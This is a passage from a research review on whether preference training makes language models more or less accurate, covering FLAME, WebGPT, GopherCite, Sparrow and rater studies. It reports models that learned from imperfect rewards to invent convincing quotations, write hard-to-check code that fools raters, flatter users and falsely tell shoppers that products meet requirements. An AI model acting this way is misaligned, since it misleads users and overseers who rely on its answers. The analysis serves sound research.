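$$\frac{S+\Delta S}{C+\Delta C} > \frac{S}{C} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} > \frac{S}{C} \qquad (\Delta C > 0).$$

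Overall precision, the share of all claims that are correct, rises only if the new claims are more accurate than the old ones. The new claims were much less accurate on biographies. They were more accurate on the other two tests, so the longer answers there had higher precision.

FActScore doesn't follow this rule exactly because it averages the percentage of correct claims across answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. This is how the ordinary model's FActScore on FAVA could fall by 1.5 points even though seven in every eight added claims were correct.

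The most likely explanation for the difference between the tests is how well known their subjects are. Lin and colleagues chose people of widely varying fame for the biographies, and a model that has learned to write at length about everyone must add details even when it knows little about the person. When asked about the little-known Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary model with preference training wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the version without preference training kept it short. When asked about the better-known Ji Sung, all the models they compared gave detailed and mostly correct answers. FAVA draws partly on Open Assistant, where people ask for things like a brief history of coffee or the significance of the American Revolution, and a model has probably read a great deal about both.

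This is an inference from two examples and what the tests contained, since Lin and colleagues did not sort their results by how familiar each subject was. In the October 2026 reproduction, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision about twice as much on Alpaca-Fact as on biographies, so filler could account for some of the difference. Some of the correct claims that preference training added may therefore have been little use to the person asking.

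### Adding factuality pairs, and the 2026 rerun

FLAME's complete method adds 4,211 factuality pairs to the preference pairs in the DPO stage. These pairs cover only instructions that ask for facts, and an automatic fact-checker ranks their answers. Adding them recovered half of the accuracy lost on biographies, brought clear gains on the other two tests, and did not lower the win rate (last column of the results). Biographies were still 1.6 points less accurate than before the DPO stage. On Alpaca Fact, the complete method added 5.8 correct claims per answer and removed 2.2 wrong ones.

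Amatya and colleagues retrained four of the five models in October 2026, again at 70 billion parameters. They did not repeat the combination that matters most here, factuality-aware SFT followed by preference pairs alone.

| Rerun by Amatya and colleagues | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 26.1% | 53.9 | 44.3 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary SFT, then preference DPO | 50.0% | 51.6 | 43.7 | 51.5 |
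| Factuality-aware SFT | 19.3% | 54.6 | 45.5 | 54.2 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then DPO on both kinds of pair | 37.7% | 54.2 | 46.2 | 50.9 |

In the replication, preference DPO lowered the ordinary model's biography score by 2.3 points, close to the 2.4 in the original. The gain on general questions did not reproduce. The ordinary model lost 0.6 points on Alpaca-Fact, compared with a gain of 3.0 in the original, and lost 3.2 on FAVA. FLAME's finding that preference training adds mostly true claims on familiar subjects is therefore less secure than its finding that the training lowers accuracy on obscure people.

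The complete method kept some of its advantage over the standard pipeline on biographies but did not improve on its own supervised stage. Its win rate was only 37.7%, compared with a published 51.2%. Correcting for length barely changed this (38.6%), so shorter answers do not explain the gap.

Most of the shortfall arose before the DPO stage. The win rate after factuality-aware SFT was slightly higher than after ordinary SFT in the original, but almost seven points lower in the rerun. DPO then raised the rerun's win rate by 18 points, close to the 22-point gain in the original. One known difference is that Lin and colleagues included examples of grading in the factuality-aware SFT data, while Amatya and colleagues left them out. Amatya and colleagues also had to replace the unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, and they could not isolate the cause with one training run.

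In both versions of the experiment, DPO makes the judge rate the answers much more favorably. The two versions give different results on whether a factuality-trained model ends up as helpful as one that never had the factuality stage.

### Human judges with the evidence in front of them

FLAME's judge could not look anything up, but several systems from 2021 and 2022 showed human judges the evidence for each answer.

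In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web in a text-based browser, collect quotations and write an answer that cites them. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Judges then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, along with their quotations, for factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. The reward model was trained only on the overall verdict.

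The best version generated 64 answers with the unchanged imitation-trained model and presented the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the imitation model's ordinary ones 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward. They also preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, which imitation alone would not normally achieve. Against the top-voted answers on Reddit, the best version won 69% of the time, with the references removed to keep the comparison fair.

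These results are strong for helpfulness, but they don't show how much the preferences changed accuracy. Nakano and colleagues found WebGPT about as accurate as the demonstrators on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum for simple explanations. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 on both counts. The comparison with GPT-3, which had no web access, doesn't separate the effects of web access, imitation and selection by reward. Nakano and colleagues also caution that references make answers look more authoritative, so users may trust the remaining mistakes.

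#### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite comes closer to the order of training at issue. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher to answer from Google search results and attach a word-for-word quotation. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They also chose the better of two answers.

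GopherCite's supervised stage used only answers that raters had marked both plausible and supported, which resembles factuality training because it favours claims backed by evidence. A reward model was then trained on human preferences over 33,242 pairs of answers and used to train the language model. The judges could check each claim against a source. The main difference from the ideal experiment is that the model answered with documents in view, so the results reflect how well it read them more than what it knew.

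The scores below are the percentages of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions is a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised, best of 64 by reward | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

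Each test had about 120 questions, so the margins of error are roughly 6 to 8 points. That makes the ten-point gains from reinforcement learning only moderately certain, but they appear on both tests, and selecting answers by reward brought much larger gains. So when judges could see the evidence, human preferences improved both how well answers were supported and how much people liked them. On Natural Questions, combining reinforcement learning with selection was no better than selection alone. Menick and colleagues suggest that the trained model's answers had become less varied, which left less to choose from.

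GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to decline a question, replying "I don't know" if the best answer's score fell below a set threshold. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

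The threshold raises the proportion of answers that are good but reduces the number of good answers. On Natural Questions, the system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones per hundred questions when it answers everything. With the threshold, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, and declines to answer the other 30. Users who would be seriously misled by a bad answer should prefer the system with the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold makes this choice, because Menick and colleagues trained the language model itself to always answer.

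#### Supported is not the same as true

GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA. Menick and colleagues tested the supervised model, selecting one of 16 answers to each question. Raters found 59.3% of the selected answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true, compared with 31.0% for Gopher with a question-answering prompt. GopherCite's answers were more often informative (96.9% against 82.2%), so the share that were both true and informative was about the same for both models (22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher).

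When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation supports the answer in a sense. The true answer would have been hard to support, because few people write web pages saying that Red Bull doesn't give you wings. Rewarding a model for claims it can support with quotations therefore discourages true answers that no one has written down.

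WebGPT's much better result may be partly due to its instructions, which told demonstrators and judges to look for trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned. But the two teams graded answers differently, and WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. Both teams also warn that even when a model shows its evidence, it can learn to pick the quotations that judges will find convincing and leave out the rest. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed.

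#### Sparrow

Later in 2022, DeepMind used the same kind of evidence in Sparrow, a dialogue model built on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Raters chose the best of several possible next turns, with search results shown beside any answer that used them. In a separate task, raters tried to make the model break one of 23 rules, such as the rule against offering financial advice. Training rewarded Sparrow both for responses that raters preferred and for following the rules.

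Raters preferred Sparrow to the prompted versions of Chinchilla. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow's preference training started from a prompted model, so we can't tell from these results whether an earlier factuality gain would have lasted.

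Glaese and colleagues describe their aims as "helpful, correct, and harmless", using "correct" instead of the usual "honest" because their methods do not address honesty directly. They also report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement followed from its evidence. Showing raters a source makes checking easier, but they still have to understand it.

### Human preferences without evidence

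Most preference training gives labellers no sources. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained first on example answers and then by RLHF. Labellers compared outputs for prompts that users had submitted to OpenAI's models. They judged InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's and found that it followed explicit constraints more reliably.

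Those judgements concern how well the model followed instructions, and an answer can follow them perfectly and still be false. The comparison is with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so it reflects the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

Lin and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with human preferences. It had by far the highest win rate, 66.2% against the same baseline, and by far the lowest biography score, 33.2. Its biographies averaged 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 wrong ones. FLAME's AI preferences produced the same pattern of more wins and lower accuracy, but in a weaker form. Meta also used different supervised data, so the preference stage may not explain the whole difference.

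Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested truthfulness at each stage of training with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They trained four pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters (three Pythia models and Llama-7B) on about 100,000 comparisons from the human preference data of Bai and colleagues. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained one copy through reinforcement learning with a reward model and another through DPO.

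Accuracy fell by an average of 25%, although truthfulness only "slightly decreases" according to the caption to the results. Both descriptions can be right if the 25% is relative, as the paper's other percentages appear to be. For example, it reports a 31% improvement on a test of ethics where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%. A relative fall of 25% would take a model from, say, 32% to 24%. With four or five options per question, guessing alone gets 20% to 25% right, so a model that starts with a low score can drop only a few points before it does no better than chance.

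Most of the fall came at the supervised stage, before any training on comparisons. That fits the earlier evidence about unfamiliar facts, because the preferred answers came from a different language model and could easily have contained facts unfamiliar to these small models. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. In FLAME, preference DPO did not lower the factuality-trained model's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which went from 29.9% to 31.5%, a difference too small to mean much. For a model that has already had factuality training, imitating preferred answers may therefore be a bigger risk on this kind of test than training on comparisons. Developers often do both with the same dataset, so a fall in accuracy attributed to "RLHF" may actually come from the imitation.

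Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but they did not test any. Their models also had no prior factuality training. The study is good evidence that general human preference data does not reliably improve truthfulness, but weak evidence of how much it would reduce truthfulness in a current model.

### Usefulness or length?

FLAME's preference training made answers longer, which can raise a win rate even if the answers are no more useful. When training started from ordinary SFT, answers grew by 64% on AlpacaEval, by similar amounts on Alpaca Fact and FAVA, and by 22% on biographies. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favours long, detailed answers.

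FLAME's published win rates do not correct for length. Dubois and colleagues changed one model's AlpacaEval win rate by 41 points just by asking it to be concise or detailed, about twice the rise FLAME got from preference training. In principle, length could account for the whole improvement. The length-controlled figure from Amatya and colleagues doesn't show whether it does, because it compares two models that were both trained with DPO on preference pairs.

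In another FLAME run, Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary SFT model on factuality pairs alone, after discarding any pair whose helpfulness grades differed by more than half a point. The remaining pairs contained little direct information about the judge's preferences, but the win rate still rose from 27.1% to 40.8%, about 60% of the rise that the preference pairs produced. Answers on AlpacaEval also became 29% longer. GPT-4 may have rewarded the extra accuracy or the extra length. Either way, much of the apparent gain in helpfulness did not require helpfulness judgements.

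Menick and colleagues found that their raters' preferences often depended more on an answer's structure than on its content, even though the raters could see the supporting quotations. This was particularly true when both answers contained much the same information.

Users sometimes want detail. One AlpacaEval instruction asks for the names of some famous actors who started on Broadway. FLAME's supervised model listed names, while the models with DPO training added information about each actor. The list already answers the question, and whether the added information improves the answer depends on what the user wants the names for and whether the information is true.

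A simple calculation shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose each correct claim is worth one unit to the user and each wrong claim costs c units. Preference training changed the value of the factuality-trained model's biographies by

$$4.1 - 9.2\,c,$$

which is positive only if c is below 0.45. A wrong claim would have to do less than half as much harm as a correct one does good. On Alpaca Fact the change is 3.3 − 1.1c, so the longer answers are better unless a wrong claim is more than three times as costly as a correct one is valuable. Someone browsing for interest might accept either bargain. For a student who will copy the biography into an essay, or a journalist who will print it, the first is a bad one, even though the judge's win rate went up by 21 points.

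A direct test would give people a task of this kind and count the errors in their finished work. FLAME and its rerun relied on an AI judge's choices, while the human evaluations of WebGPT and GopherCite asked people to assess the answers. A rater can prefer the longer biography of Marianne McAndrew without learning whether it leads to errors when someone uses it.

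## Human feedback: how it is collected and what raters reward

Human raters can look things up, unlike FLAME's AI judge. Whether they do depends on how much time and evidence developers give them and what developers ask them to judge.

### Five ways to ask

Suppose a rater sees two answers about Mary I, a thin one and a fuller one that includes an invented battle. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks one answer and gives no reason. When rating qualities separately, the rater scores each answer on a list such as relevance, fluency and accuracy, so the fuller answer can score high for detail and low for accuracy. When labeling single sentences, the rater marks the sentence about the battle as false and leaves the other three unmarked.

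Users' reactions come from the person who asked the question, who sees one answer and may tap a heart or a thumb but usually doesn't. Other judgements come later, after the user has seen the result of relying on the answer. For example, a student might include a battle from the answer in an essay and rate the answer only after the teacher crosses the battle out.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the same workers made pairwise choices and labelled sentences, so the costs of the two formats can be compared directly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected a separate rating for each quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on the hearts users gave to Meta's chatbot, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025)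 studied judgements made after the outcome.

| Format | What the rater sees | Can the rater check facts? | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Two answers to one prompt | Only with sources or a search engine; Wu and colleagues supplied passages | About 6 minutes and $1.65 per question, for six pairs |
| Ratings per quality | Two answers, scored separately | Against the prompt, if it contains the facts (an article to summarise, for example) | Four raters per answer in the study by Hosking and colleagues |
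| Sentence labels | One answer, with source passages | Yes | About 6 minutes and $1.65 per question |
| User reaction | The user's own conversation | Rarely, since many users ask because they don't know | An unpaid tap, but only one message in 1,000 gets a heart |
| Judgement after the outcome | The answer and what came of it | The outcome shows whether the advice was right | As long as the outcome takes, unless a model simulates it |

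Sentence labels take no longer to collect than pairwise choices, because comparing long answers is also slow. Writing a good answer takes about 15 minutes. However, the answers in this study were only a few sentences long. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers needed nine minutes per biography, so a rater who has a few minutes to compare two long answers cannot check most of their content.

### What an overall score leaves out

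Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error lowers an answer's overall score. They collected 900 answers to tasks that involved summarising a news article, describing a product, or explaining how to do something. Four models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer yes or no for ten types of error, such as false statements, irrelevance, and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers used a lasso regression, a linear model that drops weak predictors, to predict the overall scores from the errors.

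Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. False statements and misreported information from the prompt lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn that a wrong answer scores higher than no answer.

Those weights may understate how much raters care about truth. Crowdworkers also supplied the error labels, and they agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Noisy labels weaken any statistical link between errors and the score. Raters may penalise the falsehoods they notice but miss many others, though the training data would look the same if they noticed them and cared little.

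An attention check suggests that raters also judge by overall impression. It included some answers that came from the right model but were written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge whether statements were true regardless of the request.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. They acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased either.

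The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more in the assertive answers. Tone also led them to think that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may reward confidence, or better answers may sound more confident. They also found that the RLHF-trained Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this result preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways.

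### Hearts and thumbs

Paid raters at least have instructions to look for errors, while users react to whatever pleases them, and few react at all. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart. At a rate of one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a moderate weight and 28% more to the version with a high weight. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell as the weight on hearts rose. The helpfulness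 scores came from a reward model that reflects the choices of paid annotators.

The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Putting too much weight on hearts led the model to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People tend to give hearts in personal conversations and when saying goodbye, so a heart is weak evidence that a response is factually correct. Han and colleagues say their reward model mainly captures positive tone and recommend using it only alongside other checks, including one for factuality.

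Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing production chat models, reports that users rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the final answer, so a model trained to predict ratings favours long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to give ratings at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, which reproduces the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The reward model also relied on cues such as the type of task or the user's earlier mood instead of judging the latest response. The developers stopped training directly on these ratings and now use them only as one of several scores for ranking sampled answers.

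### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on approval and raters then try to catch its errors. They distinguish three rewards:

- R\*, the true reward, is 1 if the answer is correct. Careful people without a time limit, or a full set of software tests, decide this.
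- R^human is 1 if a person with limited time judges the answer correct.
- R^train is a cheap automatic stand-in for the person, usually a reward model learned from human judgements. Only this one is used in training.

If R^train has the same blind spots as the people it imitates, training can raise R^human without raising R\*. The share of wrong answers that raters accept shows whether this has happened:

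$$\text{false positive rate} = P\big(R^{\text{human}} = 1 \mid R^{*} = 0\big).$$

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. They first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 examples in which someone picks an answer and argues for it. The model had no factuality training, so the experiment shows how optimising for approval affects an imitation-trained model.

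They then trained it with reinforcement learning in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on about 39,000 pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

A third experiment used programming problems. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the experiment simulated human feedback with a reward of 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot, raters had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, and the simulated reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

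All the final judges were human. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

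| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin. (The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

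Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly, for instance by inventing a quotation full of statistics. It also argued for one answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same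 problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues trained on R\* instead, correctness improved and raters accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. Most of the damage therefore came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The results concern truth and persuasion more than honesty, because they do not show that the model internally treated its chosen answers as false.

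#### A problem with the question-answering experiments

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither the model nor its reward had enough information during training. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to fit a limit of roughly 480. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The model therefore had almost no way to become more accurate, and the reward models could not have detected it if it had, so training could mainly improve how convincing the model sounded.

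Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to cut long inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this, and that judges in the earlier work it follows had other aids. They also found milder cuts in the programming experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if these cuts explained most of the effect there.

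The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a question-answering model misleading, but it leaves the finding about raters largely intact. Raters who had the passage accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, regardless of why the model wrote them. They had three minutes with a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would catch the repaired model's errors more easily.

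### Raters with the right pages open

The workers in the study by Wu and colleagues had a much better chance of catching errors because they saw a few Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts for each question, along with an answer written by a person. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualifying task.

The researchers first trained T5-large, which could read the same passages, to imitate 1,000 human answers. They then trained one copy with ordinary RLHF on pairwise choices. They trained another on labels for three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The scores below come from the reward models for these errors.

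| Training | Sentences without factual errors | Relevant, non-repetitive parts | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 1,000 answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.053 |
| Then pairwise choices | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.101 |
| Then error labels | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.139 |
| Imitating all available human answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.044 |

The version trained on error labels has an advantage here because the same reward models trained and graded it. The pairwise version made fewer factual errors than before even without this advantage. Workers who checked 200 test questions by hand also found that both kinds of feedback had clearly reduced factual errors.

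Before preference training, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the model answered that Robert Borden held the office until 1920 and Arthur Meighen from 1920 to 1926. After training on pairwise choices, it correctly gave Meighen two short terms, in 1920–21 and 1926. It also added his years as party leader, which were not part of the question.

The pairwise version improved even though its reward model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. The detector for factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The figures are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but workers also agreed more with each other about specific errors than about which answer was better.

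This is the clearest case of ordinary human preferences making a model more accurate, and it required favourable conditions. The model could copy from the passages, so accuracy here mostly means reading them faithfully, as with GopherCite. The workers also had to choose between answers "based on all errors they can find", so even the plain preference version was a comparison of errors, unlike the free ratings, on which Hosking and colleagues found that falsehoods had little effect.

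### Is a search engine enough?

Most raters will not be given the relevant passages, so Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how well people check facts using the open web. Crowdworkers judged 1,918 individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. More careful raters had already determined which sentences were accurate. The crowdworkers' only task was to check facts, and they spent an average of just over two minutes per sentence. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

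A quarter of the individual verdicts were therefore wrong, even though the task was far easier than ordinary preference rating, where an answer may contain dozens of claims and raters consider more than accuracy.

Only some forms of AI assistance helped raters. The AI fact-checker was unsure about 280 of the sentences, and on these it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided people. Jain and colleagues then showed raters different parts of its output for the harder sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was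 wrong. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite conclusions made no clear difference.

The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, who were given quotations and decided by majority vote. This arrangement was right 91.3% of the time.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) is more optimistic about explanations. Its participants did not rely more on wrong AI advice when it came with an explanation of how specific pieces of evidence supported it. But the paper compared them with people who got the advice without an explanation, while Jain and colleagues compared their raters with people who had no AI help. Both findings can be true if people are misled mostly by the AI's verdict rather than its explanation. *Show me the evidence* also warns that evidence quoted out of context could be very persuasive.

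In preference training, the model being trained may supply the evidence that raters use to judge its answers. Jain and colleagues built a tool whose software guaranteed that every quotation appeared on the web page cited for it. The question-answering model of Wen and colleagues had no such check, and it made up quotations that raters believed.

Practice also helped. In a later round with the same pool of crowdworkers, individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the weaker raters may have dropped out. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference to these raters, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. General skill in the subject does not fully protect raters from error. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues knew Python, had ten minutes and could run the code, but they still accepted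 nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

All this supports the view that preference training improves accuracy when raters can check the facts. To do so, raters need a source, time to use it, and a reason to treat errors as decisive. The reward model stands in for the raters throughout training, so its input must also include the evidence they saw. Otherwise, it can only learn what a well-supported answer tends to look like.

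A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on choices from raters who had the sources and the other on choices from raters who didn't. None of these experiments did that. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues comes closest, but it gave the passages back to both the model and the reward model, and a model that can read the passage will answer better whoever is judging.

### Waiting for the outcome

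Some claims are uncheckable when the rater sees them, such as advice about which product will suit. Liang and colleagues argue that a rating given on the spot measures what the answer has led the person to expect. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit the user can expect after acting on that state of mind. The two kinds of rating then correspond to

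$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

where b is what the user now believes about the world and P is how the world is likely to be, whatever the model said. A model can raise V_now by making the user believe that a television has 8K resolution. That does nothing for V_later unless the television really has it.

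The experiment used a simulated shop in which the chatbot could see each product's features and the customer could not. The customer's benefit was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1. Another model played the customers and judged the conversations, so the preference training used AI feedback rather than human feedback. When that model gave its ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products met requirements they did not meet.

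Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so a win rate based on first impressions would not have shown the difference.

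The effect seems to extend beyond shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a general benchmark, the starting model averaged 0.44. The average was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on ratings given after the outcome. The chatbots had no earlier factuality training, so these results do not show whether training on immediate ratings would undo it.

Delayed ratings suit advice that people act on soon and whose results are easy to see, which excludes much factual writing. A reader who reads about Mary's battle outside London in a chatbot's answer may never find out that it didn't happen. Simulating the outcome helps only if the simulating model already has the correct information.

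## Honesty and stated confidence

Training on immediate ratings might have left the chatbots that misled shoppers with an inaccurate picture of the products, or it might have left that picture accurate but led the chatbots to stop reporting it. Shoppers receive the same falsehood in both cases, but the chatbot is dishonest only in the second. To distinguish the two, researchers have to compare a model's statements with a separate measure of what it internally treats as true.

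### The Bullshit Index

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made both measurements on chatbots trained on immediate ratings in the same simulated shop. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to steer people away from it.

In each scenario, a customer needs a particular feature and the chatbot can see the specifications of three products. The researchers wrote three versions of the cheapest product's specification: one states that the product has the feature, one states that it doesn't, and one omits this information. A suitable product at the lowest price would please the customer most, so a chatbot trained to please has the strongest incentive to misdescribe the cheapest product.

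A second language model read each reply and recorded what the chatbot claimed. The researchers estimated the chatbot's belief, p, by separately asking it whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options, and taking the probability it gave to "yes".

The Bullshit Index measures how loosely the claims follow the beliefs. Let y be 1 if the chatbot claims that the feature is there and 0 if it claims that it is not. Then

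$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where μ₁ is the average belief behind the "yes" claims, μ₀ is the average belief behind the "no" claims, σ_p is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "yes". The quantity r is an ordinary correlation for the case where one variable has only two values.

Suppose a chatbot's beliefs about four products are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it claims the feature for the first two only, μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2, σ_p is 0.316 and q is 0.5. That gives r = 0.95 and an index of 0.05. Other patterns of claims give different values:

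| Claims for beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Yes, yes, no, yes | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |

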